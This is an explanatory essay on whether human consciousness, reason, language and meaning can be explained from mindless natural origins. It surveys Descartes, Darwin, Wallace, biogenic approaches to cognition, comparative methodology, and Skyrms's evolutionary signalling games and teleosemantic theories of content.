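# Can human consciousness be explained from non-conscious origins without treating humans as an exception?

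## What is to be explained, and what would it mean to assume that humans are distinct?

Human beings feel, perceive, remember, reason and talk, and in everyday speech people call all of this "mind" or "consciousness". Biologists trace the human species back through earlier animals to organisms without nervous systems, and those organisms back to chemistry. According to this history, creatures that think and feel descend from things that did neither. Philosophers, evolutionary biologists and comparative psychologists disagree about whether one kind of explanation can cover the whole descent, or whether human reason and language need something extra.

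The dispute centres on the rule that an explanation of mind must begin with natural processes that neither think nor feel, and must not treat reason or language as exempt from natural causes. The rule is meant to prevent explanations of reasoning that begin with a reasoner, since these leave the reasoning unexplained. Whether anyone can follow the rule depends a good deal on which part of the mind they are trying to explain.

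### One burnt hand, several things to explain

A woman leans on a stove that somebody has left on. Her hand jerks back before she feels anything, because the nerve circuit for that movement runs through the spinal cord and does not need a signal from the brain. Then her hand hurts. She thinks "that stove is hot", turns it off, and warns her son to keep away. The next day she is more careful around the stove.

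Her pain is an instance of *phenomenal consciousness*, or *experience* for short. There is something it is like to be a creature that feels pain or sees red. Her caution the next day depends on *cognition*, which includes perceiving, learning, remembering, deciding and similar processes, whether or not the creature experiences them. Her thought about the stove has *intentionality*, the property of being about something, and it can be wrong. If she had touched a hot pan on a cold stove, the thought would be false, but her hand would hurt just as much. She turns the stove off because it is hot, which takes *rationality*, the capacity to believe and act for reasons. Some authors grant this capacity to any animal that adjusts its behaviour sensibly, while others reserve it for creatures that can ask whether a reason is a good one. Warning her son takes language, in which speakers combine signs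 to say things that nobody has said before. If she also thinks "I have burnt myself", she shows self-awareness, because she identifies herself as the one with the burn. The heating of the skin and the flow of charged particles along the nerve are *non-cognitive processes*, which involve no thought, meaning or experience.

Suppose a physiologist could trace every step from a burn on a hot stove to the next day's caution. That would explain the learning, but it would not obviously explain why any of the steps hurt. Philosophers call the general question of why any physical process comes with experience the hard problem. A full explanation of the pain would still not explain how a thought can be about a stove. A newborn baby can presumably feel pain without having any idea of stoves, and an adult who sees the ring glow can think "that stove is hot" without feeling pain. Nor does such a thought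 guarantee a sensible response, since a distracted person can reach for a pan they know is hot. Explaining one of these capacities therefore does little to explain the others. A good theory of animal learning would still leave pain to be explained, and failure to explain pain would not show that reasoning lacks natural causes.

### How a capacity arose and what it consists in

Explaining even a single capacity can mean saying how it came about or saying what it consists in, and we can have one explanation without the other. A watchmaker can show how a watch's springs and wheels keep time without knowing who invented the mechanism. Natural selection perhaps spread the nervous machinery behind pain because animals that avoided and remembered burns left more offspring than others. That history would explain why the machinery exists, but not what makes the activity of these nerves painful.

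The physicist John Tyndall posed the second question in an 1868 address. Alfred Russel Wallace, the naturalist who arrived at natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, quoted it at length in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870). Tyndall imagined that our senses were refined enough to follow every molecule of the brain through all its motions, and that we also knew all the matching thoughts and feelings. He said we would still be as far as ever from knowing how the two connect. More facts about our ancestors would not help, because Tyndall's question is not about the past.

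Intentionality is harder to separate from its origins. According to teleosemantics, what a mental state represents depends on what natural selection shaped that state, or the mechanism that makes or uses it, to do. If so, a thought's meaning consists partly in its history. Few people would be tempted to say the same of pain, because a burn seems to hurt regardless of what happened to one's ancestors.

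### Three claims that need not go together

People who say that the human mind is "just part of nature" may be asserting any of three things.

- The origins claim: minds arose from processes that had no consciousness.
- The methodological claim: explanations of mind must start from non-cognitive processes and may not exempt reason or language from natural causes.
- The continuity claim: human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind.

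These are easy to confuse, but a person can hold some of them without the rest. Someone might accept the origins claim, that every mind on Earth came from mindless matter, but break the methodological rule by insisting that reasoning, once it exists, is governed only by logic and not by causes. A researcher might adopt the rule as a working policy without deciding whether the origins claim is true. A panpsychist, who thinks that experience in some simple form is a basic feature of matter, denies that anything had a wholly unconscious origin, but may still want reason and language to be explained by ordinary natural causes.

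The continuity claim is also independent of the other two, as cases from the history of biology show. Pence (2020), in *Four Paradigms in Comparative Psychology*, used Darwin's notebooks to date his belief that animals reason. Darwin's notes on animal foresight and reasoning begin before 28 September 1838, when he had the key idea of natural selection after reading Malthus on population. This conflicts with the standard story, in which Darwin first worked out how bodies evolve and then extended the idea to minds. In one early entry, he names the kinship of human and animal intellects as a major difference between himself and Lamarck, who already believed that species change. Lamarck doubted that animals reason, and Buffon, another early evolutionist, wrote that nothing animals do involves reflection or thought. So some evolutionists rejected mental continuity, and Darwin accepted it before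 he had his theory. Pence traces Darwin's conviction to the reforming, animal-loving circles in which he grew up. Whether or not that fully explains it, the dates make it hard to treat continuity as a mere deduction from natural selection.

Anyone who accepts the origins claim and the methodological claim but rejects continuity must first say what "different in kind" means. *Hominins, Apes, and the Imago Dei*, in Church Life Journal, distinguishes a weak sense from a strong one. In the weak sense, humans differ in kind from other apes because their lineage, which split off some six or seven million years ago, developed traits that the other apes lack. This is true but nearly trivial, since every other branch also has traits of its own. In the strong sense, humans form a new domain, differing from other animals roughly as animals differ from plants.

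A person can believe the strong version and still hold that natural evolution produced the difference between humans and other animals. Evolution by small steps does not rule out a difference in kind. An elephant descends by small steps from fish-like creatures that lived some 500 million years ago, yet it is a very different kind of animal. On this view, which one might call *an evolved difference in kind*, natural causes such as selection produced human reason or language at every step, and the result was still something of a new sort. Whether the human mind is in fact like this is a matter for modern evidence and argument, but the view is at least consistent. The methodological claim forbids an investigator only to assume a human exception at the start, by declaring that reason needs no natural causes, so an investigator who accepts it can still find a difference at the end.

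### From Descartes to Darwin

Descartes provides the clearest early case of an exemption for humans, even though he strongly favoured natural explanations. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), he imagined a new world in which God creates a chaos of matter, fixes the laws of nature and then lets matter follow them. Heavens, planets, tides, mountains and plants form without further design. Descartes thought it more likely that God had made the real world complete from the beginning, but held that material things are much easier to understand when we see them form gradually.

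Descartes stopped his derivation at living bodies, admitting that he knew too little to derive animals and humans from their elements. He instead supposed a ready-made human body without a rational soul. He found that matter and its laws could explain all the functions of that body that people share with animals and that need no thinking, such as the heartbeat. The functions that depend on thought appeared only when he supposed that God had separately created a rational soul and joined it to the body.

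Descartes argued for drawing the line there with two tests for mind, from the same part of the *Discourse*. The first test concerns language. Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, and even words that suit the occasion, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place. But it could not arrange words in ever new ways to answer whatever people say to it, as even the dullest human being can. The second test concerns action. A machine might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others because it works from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Descartes judged that animals fail both tests.

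In 1649 Descartes wrote to the English philosopher Henry More that animals are automata made by nature, far more splendid than artificial ones. It is less clear how much of mental life this denies them. Zeno Vendler, in *Descartes on Sensation*, points out that Descartes used the French and Latin words for "thought" broadly enough to include feelings and sensations. In that sense, an automaton that moves "without thought" has no pain either. John Cottingham, in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, which quotes the letter to More, insists that explaining all of an animal's movements mechanically does not show that it has no soul. The two tests concern flexible speech and action, so a dog could fail them and still feel pain when it burns its paw.

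Eighteenth-century critics narrowed the gap between humans and animals by crediting animals with more mental abilities. Rasmussen, in *Invertebrate Psychology before and after Darwin*, describes how the French philosopher Étienne Condillac imagined a statue and gave it one sense at a time, starting with smell. Condillac argued that smell alone would be enough for memory, which could grow into association and even imagination. The entomologist Antoine Réaumur watched insects at work and, by analogy with human behaviour, attributed some degree of intelligence to them. Condillac granted animals much of cognition but, as Pence notes, held that they cannot reflect because they have no language.

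The philologist Friedrich Max Müller defended that remaining part with evidence from language. In lectures of 1861 he granted animals sensation, perception, memory, will, pleasure and pain, and an intellect able to compare one perception with another. He denied them language, which he compared to the Rubicon, and he did not think that natural selection could ever make words out of animal cries. Müller had traced the words of many languages back to roots, and he argued that each root expresses a general idea, such as giving or stretching, rather than a particular thing. He thought that imitated noises and cries of pain could not yield such roots. He therefore took language to be the outward sign of an inner power to form general ideas, which he identified with reason. The argument is weak where it moves from roots to the origin of language, because roots are only the oldest layer that comparison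 of languages can reach, and speech may have had a long history before them.

Wallace also treated humans as an exception, but for a different reason. He argued that selection can only give a creature what is useful to it at the time. He cited average skull capacities of 94 cubic inches for Germanic Europeans and 82 for Australians and Tasmanians, and no more than 34½ for the largest gorilla then known. On a common scale, he put apes at 10, the peoples he called "savages" at 26 and "civilised man" at 32. He believed that these "savages" lived by faculties hardly greater than those of animals, and so needed a brain only slightly larger than a gorilla's. Since their brains were almost as large as a philosopher's, he concluded that a superior intelligence must have prepared the organ in advance, guiding human development as a breeder guides cattle.

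Wallace's argument depends less on the brain measurements than on his estimate of what people needed their brains for. He took the absence of higher mathematics and abstract vocabulary as proof that hunting and gathering demands little of the mind, which is a Victorian prejudice rather than an observation. If such a life needs planning, teaching, negotiation and a large store of knowledge, the brain has no surplus capacity to explain. One contemporary reviewer instead attacked the link between brain size and intellect, remarking that elephants and whales have larger brains than Cuvier or Napoleon, according to SciPer's summary of a review of *Contributions to the Theory of Natural Selection*, the book in which Wallace's essay appeared. Still, Wallace presented the human exemption as a conclusion from evidence rather than an assumption, so others could challenge it by correcting the evidence.

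Wallace treated the origin of consciousness as a separate difficulty. He reasoned that if one particle of matter is unconscious, adding a thousand more cannot make the collection conscious. He concluded that either all matter is conscious or consciousness is something distinct from matter. This argument does not depend on anything specific to humans, so if it works, it applies to a dog's pain as much as to a human's.

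Darwin answered the exceptions a year later. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin (1871) conceded that the gap between the lowest human mind and that of the highest animal is immense. He imagined an ape admitting that it could plan a raid on a garden and crack nuts with a stone, but could not shape a stone into a tool, do mathematics or feel disinterested love for all living creatures. Yet he held that the difference was "certainly one of degree and not of kind", because memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason all appear in animals, at least in rudimentary form. If self-consciousness and abstraction are unique to humans, Darwin suggested, they may be by-products of other advanced faculties, which themselves owe much to the long use of a highly developed language. This account makes language as important as Müller had, but treats it as something that developed naturally.

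In a later edition, Darwin replied to Müller that a dog often seems to recognise a distant dog as *a dog*, since its manner changes when it gets closer and finds a friend. He took this as an example of a general idea held without words. Müller's side could answer that a dog can react alike to all dogs without having the idea of a dog, and watching its behaviour will not settle which description is correct.

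Darwin's chain of comparisons also doesn't reach back to the origin of mental powers. He argued that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is greater than that between an ape and a human, and that countless intermediate creatures fill the larger gap. But a lamprey already has senses and a brain. Darwin declined to guess how mental powers first arose in the lowest organisms, a question he considered as hopeless in his own time as the origin of life.

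## Should the explanation start from humans or from simple organisms?

The philosopher Pamela Lyon thinks that researchers should start with the simplest organisms, which Darwin declined to do. In *The biogenic approach to cognition*, Lyon (2006) complained that half a century of cognitive science had produced a great deal of data but no agreement about what cognition is or does. Most researchers take human cognition as the model and work down from it to a general concept. Lyon calls this the *anthropogenic approach*. In the *biogenic approach*, researchers begin with what all living things must do, such as taking in energy and coping with changes around them. They then ask psychological questions as if they were biological ones, and work up to humans.

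Lyon's distinction is about where to look first, so it is separate from the methodological claim, which limits what an explanation may take for granted. A neuroscientist could start with human memory, which would make the inquiry anthropogenic, and still explain it entirely through cells and natural selection, without treating humans as an exception.

In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer say that the distinction between starting from humans and starting from biology marks "a methodological bias, a strategic calculation" and not a belief about what exists. Someone who starts from humans may end up finding minds everywhere, as a panpsychist does. Someone who starts from biology may discover that cognition is as widespread as respiration, or that only some lineages have it, as with song learning in birds. Lyon and Keijzer also call the two approaches complementary, since people want to know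 how the human mind works. They claim only that the biogenic approach, which starts from biology, is the better way to find out what cognition in general is.

Two founders of modern psychology show how the choice affects research. Wilhelm Wundt asked people to report when they noticed changes in a light or a sound, which works only with subjects who can report. William James also drew on his own experience, but he took the mark of mind to be pursuing future ends and choosing the means to reach them, which an observer can look for in a frog.

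### What the human stain hides

The Gram stain is a violet dye that some bacteria retain and others lose, depending on the structure of their cell walls. This difference is real, but biologists once read too much into it. They thought it marked a major natural division, like the one between animals and plants, until molecular research showed that bacteria from the two groups exchange genes and coordinate their behaviour.

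Lyon and Keijzer think that starting from humans has had a similar effect on the study of mind. Because abstract reasoning and language-like thought stand out, researchers treat them as the signs of cognition and neglect less obvious ones. They most neglect *basic behaviour*, which apes and insects share. An animal moves over the ground, its movements change what it senses, and what it senses guides the next movement. Leading psychologists of the early twentieth century studied such behaviour even in amoebae, but their successors in the second half of the century mostly did not. Their favourite example to justify this was the digger wasp *Sphex*, which leaves its paralysed prey at the entrance of its burrow while it goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the prey a little way off, the wasp drags it back and inspects again, and may do so many times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made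 the wasp famous as a case of mindless routine, but Lyon and Keijzer call the story a caricature because later experiments found the behaviour to be more complex.

Even the computer model of the mind, which seems neutral between species, began with humans. When Alan Turing devised his idealised computing machine in 1936, "computers" were people who did long calculations by following set rules, and he meant the machine to capture what they did.

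Lyon and Keijzer trace another familiar difficulty, the idea of a little observer inside the head, to introspection. When people look inward, they seem to find an "I" that receives perceptions and decides what to do. A theorist who trusts this impression is likely to include such an observer in the explanation, which breaks the methodological rule. Descartes's physiological account of animal perception and movement did not need one.

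All this shows that researchers neglected simple behaviour and that introspection can mislead them. It is weaker evidence that starting from humans kept cognitive scientists from agreeing about their subject. Cognition may just be hard to define, and biogenic theorists disagree about it too. Some, including the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, hold that all life is cognition.

Lyon and Keijzer draw the line a little higher. On their view, minimal cognition begins when a whole organism moves about in response to what it senses, with or without a nervous system. Their test case is bacteria, many of which swim towards food and away from harmful substances. To do so, a bacterium has to register whether conditions are better or worse than they were a moment ago, which requires a simple form of memory. It uses a sensor and a second protein that regulates the response, and chemical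 groups attach to molecules in the cell and come off again as the system works. Related chemistry carries signals inside human nerve cells. The pathways that steer the bacterium are distinct from those that digest its food, so Lyon and Keijzer can separate cognition from metabolism.

A bacterium uses a trace of the past to steer, which a bent spring does not do, so it seems too dismissive to say, as a critic could, that the bacterium "remembers" only as the spring does. Still, the word "memory" covers much more in humans. Lyon and Keijzer describe their proposal as the sketch of an option, and they say that theories of this kind do not necessarily imply any experience.

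### Do we know mind only from our own case?

Lyon and Keijzer themselves state a serious argument for starting with humans. Human cognition is the only example of cognition that everybody accepts. People invented words like "perceive" and "remember" to make sense of their own lives, and they apply them to other animals because of a resemblance. A biologist who knew nothing of human memory would have no reason to say that a bacterium remembers. If this argument is right, we cannot avoid starting from ourselves, whatever we call our method.

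Proponents of the biogenic approach accept most of this. We got our words for cognition from humans, and any adequate theory of cognition will have to cover humans. But the example from which we learn a concept does not have to remain the standard for it. A leech's heart and a human heart look very different and did not come from a common ancestral heart, yet both pump fluid around a body, and we don't consider the leech's heart a defective version of ours. Heat is perhaps a closer comparison. People first knew heat by touch, and the earliest thermometers had to agree roughly with what people felt. Thermometers later corrected touch by showing that a metal railing and a wooden bench left out overnight are the same temperature, though the railing feels colder.

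Starting from simple organisms works well for abilities that we can identify by what they do. For example, we can ask what memory does for a fruit fly and devise a test for it. Experience is harder to study this way, because we have no instrument that measures pain.

### Sorting abilities as biologists sort teeth

If humans do not set the standard for an ability such as memory, researchers need another way to decide which creatures have it. In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor (2022) proposes borrowing one from biologists who compare species. She points out that no biologist treats the cat's skull as the reference skull and other skulls as less than the real thing. Yet psychologists treat the human form of an ability in much this way when they compare animals with people. Endel Tulving, who studied memory of events one has lived through, wrote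 that other species lack this capacity in its "full-fledged" form, and Figdor asks what makes the human form the full one.

She relies on the distinction between a *character*, which is a trait that biologists define across species, and a *phenotype*, which is the form that trait takes in one species or individual. The narwhal's tusk and the human canine look nothing alike, but both are canine teeth because of how they develop and where they sit in the jaw. The canine tooth is the character, and the tusk is the narwhal's phenotype. Species may share a character because they inherited it from a common ancestor or because it evolved more than once. Either way, biologists have to define the character before they can trace its history.

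The distinction helps with claims that some ability is uniquely human. Every species has its own phenotypes, so it is trivial that only humans have *human* memory. Finding that only humans have a certain character would be a discovery. People thought menopause was unique to humans until biologists found it in killer whales and pilot whales, which they could do only because nobody had defined menopause as exclusively human. Figdor wants psychologists to define reasoning, memory and language in the same way, so that they would need evidence to conclude that any of these is unique to humans.

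Figdor's most detailed example is stereopsis, a form of depth vision in which the brain uses differences between the two eyes' images to work out how far away things are. Figdor (2024), in *Individuating Cognitive Characters*, recounts how researchers had to keep revising their idea of it. Charles Wheatstone demonstrated stereopsis in humans in 1838, and scientists long thought that only humans had it. A study published in 1970 found it in macaques, which suggested that it might be limited to mammals. In 1983 Samuel Rossel reported it in the praying mantis, an insect that ambushes moving prey.

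Mantis stereopsis works differently from ours. Humans can compare two still images and pick out a motionless object that matches its background, although we are poor at judging distance by stereopsis alone. Mantis stereopsis relies on motion and changes in brightness. It lets the mantis judge the distance of moving prey, but it does not reveal the outline of prey that keeps still and is camouflaged well enough.

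In 2017, Vivek Nityananda and Jenny Read proposed a broader definition of stereopsis to account for such findings. They defined it as the ability to gain information about three-dimensional structure by comparing light that arrives at the same time along different lines of sight. This definition no longer requires two eyes, so it can include mantis shrimps, which have several lines of sight within a single compound eye. It also leaves open whether an animal has to compute depth before it can use the information.

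Some psychologists object that mantises do not have true stereopsis, because it includes an experience of depth. Figdor replies that they may treat the experience as part of the human phenotype or as part of the character itself, but should say which they mean. If it is part of the human phenotype, mantises have stereopsis whether or not they experience depth. If it is part of the character, researchers would have to show that a species experiences depth before crediting it with stereopsis. Figdor rejects the inference from "mantises lack human stereopsis" to "mantises lack stereopsis".

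This seems right in principle, but facts about descent do not settle which features belong in a definition. Plant cells, for example, send electrical signals over long distances. In 2021 Sergio Miguel-Tomé and Rodolfo Llinás proposed a definition of nervous systems that includes plants, while accepting that plants have no neurons. Many biologists see no reason to change the definition. Figdor herself criticises researchers who credit bacteria, slime moulds and plants with cognitive abilities merely because something in them plays a roughly similar role. She thinks the definition of an evolved ability must also refer to the bodies that carry it out, and that a species' place in the family tree affects how much evidence we should want. She is therefore considerably more cautious about bacteria than Lyon and Keijzer are.

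Figdor (2026) applies this outlook to the mind-body problem. Philosophers have usually asked how the human mind relates to the human body. In *The 21st Century Mind-Body Problem*, Figdor argues that research on other species is turning this into a problem about how to organise many kinds of minds into a hierarchy that reflects their evolutionary relationships. In a 2025 lecture with almost the same title, she proposed first classifying types of mental ability, then mapping them onto the evolutionary tree, and only then relating them to types of brain. The 2026 paper also discusses claims about possible artificial consciousness. In a research project of the same year, *Biological Modality and the Mind/Body Problem*, Figdor suggests that it is premature to rule out cognition and consciousness in artificial devices.

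Much of this work remains to be done. Other researchers proposed using the evolution of bodies to help explain advanced cognition. Figdor (2025), in *How to build a phylogenetic bridge to charismatic cognition*, replied that it was not clear how to get from one to the other.

### Beginning with the simplest experience

The mantis can count as having stereopsis because the revised definition leaves out experience. The philosopher Walter Veit wants to study experience itself from the bottom up. In *The Role of Consciousness in Adaptive Behavior* (2024), he argues that scientists have long treated human consciousness as the full version and looked for traces of it elsewhere. He would rather ask why even the most minimal experience evolved. He proposes that pleasant and unpleasant feelings came first because they helped animals choose between actions.

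Veit mainly argues that starting from humans makes it hard to tell which features of experience are basic and which are peculiar to us. People might think, for instance, that all experience must involve a sense of self or an inner voice, when these could have evolved late. In his 2023 book chapter *The Explanandum*, he adds that different species have different norms. A European mole sees much less colour than most people do, but this is normal for a mole. Veit still uses evidence from humans and calls human consciousness a very important data point, objecting only to using it as the model for consciousness in other species.

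Christian de Weerd, a philosopher who has written several replies to Veit, thinks this relies too heavily on evolution. *As Above, so Below?* (de Weerd, 2025) defends starting with humans and extending the findings step by step to other animals. In a typical human experiment, researchers might flash a word on a screen so briefly that people only sometimes see it, then compare what happens in the brain when they do and don't. This method depends on people saying what they saw, which a snail or an animal that died 500 million years ago can't do. De Weerd accepts that animals with complicated lives may have needed some way to weigh one option against another, but points out that this could be true whether or not the weighing involved any experience. *How to Live in the Moment* (de Weerd and Dung, 2025) extends the objection to any approach that makes evolution the main test of theories about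 consciousness.

In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit replies that his critics attribute to him a restriction he doesn't accept. He sees no reason to ignore experiments on human consciousness, just as biologists who study the evolution of the eye don't ignore experiments on human eyes. But he compares consciousness research with immunology, where studying the human immune system gives us a theory of that system, not of immune systems in general. He also argues that evidence from humans becomes less reliable the further we move from our own branch of the evolutionary tree.

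The immunology comparison justifies studying many species, but it does less to answer de Weerd's objection. Biologists can watch a fly's immune system attack bacteria, so they can identify it as an immune system without asking whether it resembles ours. To study experience, researchers first need reports from humans to separate conscious cases from unconscious ones. They can infer from fossils and ways of life which animals had difficult choices to make, but not whether choosing felt like anything. Veit uses human experiments to close that gap, so his approach, though broader than de Weerd's, still depends on the human case.

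### Errors in both directions

Wherever researchers begin, they have to decide how much to read into an animal's behaviour. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a fox terrier, Tony, who could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn, and knew that Tony had first lifted the latch by accident while poking his head through the railings. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have concluded that Tony understood latches. In 1894 Morgan published the rule that psychologists call *Morgan's canon*, which says that researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it.

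Morgan later explained that his canon does not rule out a higher faculty where there is independent evidence that the animal has it, though people often quote the canon as if it banned talk of animal reasoning. His work with Tony is hard to fault because he found out how the behaviour arose. The ranking of faculties into higher and lower is more doubtful. If "higher" just means "more like what humans do", the canon builds the human standard into the rules of evidence.

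The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that fear of treating animals as human had led scientists into the opposite mistake. He called it *anthropodenial*, which means refusing, before looking at the evidence, to see humanlike traits in animals or animal-like traits in ourselves. He also argued that simplicity can favor seeing such traits. If two closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, it is simpler to suppose that the same mental process is at work in both than that each evolved its own. This is a good reason to take likenesses between humans and chimpanzees seriously. It is a much weaker reason when the species are distantly related. Humans and mantises, for example, both judge distance by stereopsis, but in different ways.

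Scientists often measure animals against an inflated picture of what people do, an error that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*. For example, a scientist might deny that a crow understands a tool unless it grasps the unseen forces involved. But a diner who slides a folded napkin under the leg of a wobbly table probably isn't thinking about forces either. If habit and some trial and error are enough for us to say that the diner understands, the crow should not have to meet a stricter test.

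Scientists also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Some treat "no mind" as the null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until evidence refutes it. The animal behaviour researcher John Kennedy, whom Lyon and Keijzer quote, hoped in 1992 that scientists would stop assuming that animals have minds. Schnell and Vallortigara (2019) took a milder line on octopuses, calling scientific talk of an octopus "mind" empirically vacuous and asking researchers to study measurable mechanisms.

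In statistics, though, a null hypothesis predicts how likely each result is. If a jay choosing between two places to look for food is right in 18 trials out of 20, we can reject the hypothesis that it was guessing, because a guessing bird would do that well only about twice in ten thousand sets of trials. We still don't know whether the jay remembered hiding the food or had learned to follow some cue. A score of 11 wouldn't show that it had no memory, since it might not have been hungry. "The jay has no mind" predicts neither result. It is a policy about what to believe in the meantime, and it needs a defence like any other policy.

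The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober defend a different default, on what they call Copernican grounds. Astronomers assume that the Earth does not occupy a special place in the universe unless they have evidence that it does. Similarly, they argue, if life on other planets has produced creatures whose behaviour is as sophisticated as ours, it would be remarkably lucky for us to have experience while all of them lacked it, so we should presume that they have it too. One could object that only creatures with experience can wonder about their luck, so even a lone conscious species would ask this question. The argument also covers only creatures whose behaviour is as complex as ours, so it does not settle whether snails or worms have experience.

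The philosopher Kristin Andrews goes much further. Her book *How to Study Animal Minds* (2020) examined the methods of a field whose researchers worry a great deal about imprecise thinking. She has since proposed that scientists should assume all animals are conscious and study experience in very simple animals, where it may be easier to understand, instead of arguing about which species qualify. This assumption might well help research, but that wouldn't make it true, and scientists can study worms without first deciding what worms feel. Nityananda and Read's research on mantises required only that they take Rossel's 1983 results seriously enough to ask what mantises were doing, not that they assume every insect has stereopsis.

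## How could meaning and understanding arise from processes that have neither?

The bacteria that Lyon and Keijzer describe keep a chemical trace of conditions a moment ago and steer by it. This leaves open whether the trace is *about* food, as the thought "that stove is hot" is about a stove. In a passage quoted in Horst's *Evolutionary Explanation and Consciousness* (2002), the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked for a theory that specifies, without using any notion of meaning, when one bit of the world is about another. "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else," he wrote. This requirement applies the methodological claim to meaning, and it rules out any explanation in which somebody decides what a sign will stand for.

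### A code that nobody chose

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game in which a sender sees something a receiver cannot, and sends a signal that has no meaning yet. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) asked what happens if the players are not clever and merely reproduce, or copy one another, at different rates.

Imagine two species of bird in the same wood. The lookouts perch high up and can see whether an approaching predator is a hawk or a snake, which are equally likely. They can whistle or click. The foragers feed on the ground and can't see the predator, but when they hear a call they can dive into a bush, which is right for a hawk, or fly up, which is right for a snake. When a forager does the right thing, it and the lookout both score 1. Otherwise both score 0.

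Two codes would work. In code A, lookouts whistle for hawks and click for snakes, and foragers dive at a whistle and fly up at a click. Code B swaps the two sounds. Let x be the share of lookouts that use code A, and y the share of foragers that do. The rest use code B.

A lookout with code A succeeds whenever it meets a forager with code A, so its average score is y. A lookout with code B scores 1 − y on average. The average for all lookouts, which is also the overall rate of success, is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Skyrms uses a standard model of selection, the replicator dynamics, in which the share of a strategy grows in proportion to its present size and to how far its score exceeds the average:

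dx/dt = x[y − xy − (1 − x)(1 − y)]

Since y − xy equals (1 − x)y, we can take out the factor (1 − x), which leaves y − (1 − y), or 2y − 1. The same steps work for the foragers. So

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Code A therefore spreads among lookouts when more than half the foragers use it, and among foragers when more than half the lookouts do.

If 60% of each species starts with code A, the birds succeed 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Both rates of change are 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, so both shares rise, and each share's rise speeds up the other's. When the shares reach 80%, the birds succeed 68% of the time, and as the shares approach 100%, so does success. If 40% of each species starts with code A, success is again 52%, but now 2x − 1 and 2y − 1 are both −0.2, so code A dies out. The birds end up with code B, in which a whistle goes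 with snakes, and they succeed just as perfectly.

In general, the birds settle on code A if x + y is more than 1 and on code B if it is less. If the sum is exactly 1, they drift towards an even mixture, which the slightest disturbance upsets. The starting mixture, which is a matter of chance, determines what a whistle will mean, since nothing in its sound suits it to hawks. No bird needs to want a code or know that it has one.

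Learning can also produce a shared code, without selection over generations. Skyrms describes a learner that works like a set of urns. The sender has one urn for each state of the world, with balls of two colours standing for the two signals. It draws a ball from the urn for the current state, sends that signal, and adds another ball of the same colour if the receiver then does the right thing. The receiver does the same with an urn for each signal. With two equally likely states, mathematicians have proved that such learners arrive at a shared code with probability one. In the experiments of *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), small groups of people also quickly developed conventions in Lewis's game. But those players could already talk and reason, so the urns are better evidence that a code can arise without a thinker.

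The game assumes that the lookouts can already tell hawks from snakes, that the foragers already have two ways to escape, and that nobody gains by deceiving anyone. But telling two things apart here only means responding differently to them, which a bacterium can do.

### Signals that stay partly uninformative

Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning is a "moral certainty", but he took this back in a later chapter, *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*. The claim holds when there are two equally likely states, even if the population includes lookouts that ignore the predator and foragers that ignore the call. It fails in slightly more complicated cases.

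Suppose 90% of the predators are hawks. A forager that dives at every call will be right 90% of the time, whichever call it hears. If half the lookouts always whistle and the other half always click, a forager that responds differently to the two calls will be right only half the time, so selection removes it. The calls then carry no information about the predator, and the population can stay that way. Occasional mutation can prevent this if neither predator is too much more common than the other. Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger calculated that, with small and equal mutation rates, signalling always evolves if the probability of the more common predator is below a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. Greater danger from the rare predator can also help signalling evolve, since a bird that ignores it may die.

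With three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, a population can get stuck with a partial code. Senders use one signal for two of the states and the other two signals interchangeably for the third, so receivers succeed two thirds of the time. This happened in 4.7% of Kevin Zollman's computer simulations, and the rest reached a full code, with a different signal for each state. When Skyrms's simulations included a little mutation, they always came close to a full code. Huttegger (2007) proved in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* that both partial and perfect communication can emerge under selection. The human players in *David Lewis in the Lab* also had more trouble with three states or unequal odds.

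None of this counts much against a natural explanation of meaning, because real signals are often vague or redundant. Selection and learning can still give a signal a use it did not have before, even when there are no meanings at the start.

### What the frog's eye is for

A theory of meaning has to explain how a signal can be wrong. Suppose a bird acting as lookout whistles at a passing pigeon. We would like to call this a false alarm. But a record of past whistles shows only that most came with hawks and a few with pigeons. That is consistent with the whistle meaning "hawk or pigeon", in which case the lookout made no mistake.

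Teleosemantics takes the needed standard from biology. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by doing so. A heart that stops still has this function, which is why we say it has failed. Likewise, according to teleosemantics, a signal is false when it does not match what it is supposed to match, given what selection favoured it for.

Philosophers have worked out the details using the example of a frog, which flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and a prey-catching mechanism uses it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, the philosopher Ruth Millikan starts with the mechanism that uses the signal, whose job is to provide food. When it did so in the usual way in the past, there was food where the frog aimed its tongue. So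 on her account, the signal represents *frog food, here, now*, and it is false if the frog snaps at a pellet instead.

Karen Neander starts with the visual system, which produces the signal. The frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement. They have never been able to detect whether a thing is nutritious, so natural selection cannot have favoured them for doing so. Neander therefore concludes that the signal represents *something small, dark and moving*. A frog that snaps at a moving pellet gets no meal, but on her theory it has not misperceived anything. A frog with a damaged thalamus, a relay station in the brain, may snap at an experimenter's hand, and then its signal is false on Neander's theory too.

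Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine which of these descriptions is correct. If every small, dark, moving thing in a pond is a fly, and every fly is small, dark and moving, then snapping at one is as useful to a frog as snapping at the other. The frogs' history fits "detects flies" and "detects small, dark, moving things" equally well. Millikan and Neander each offer a rule that picks out one description, but their rules pick out different ones.

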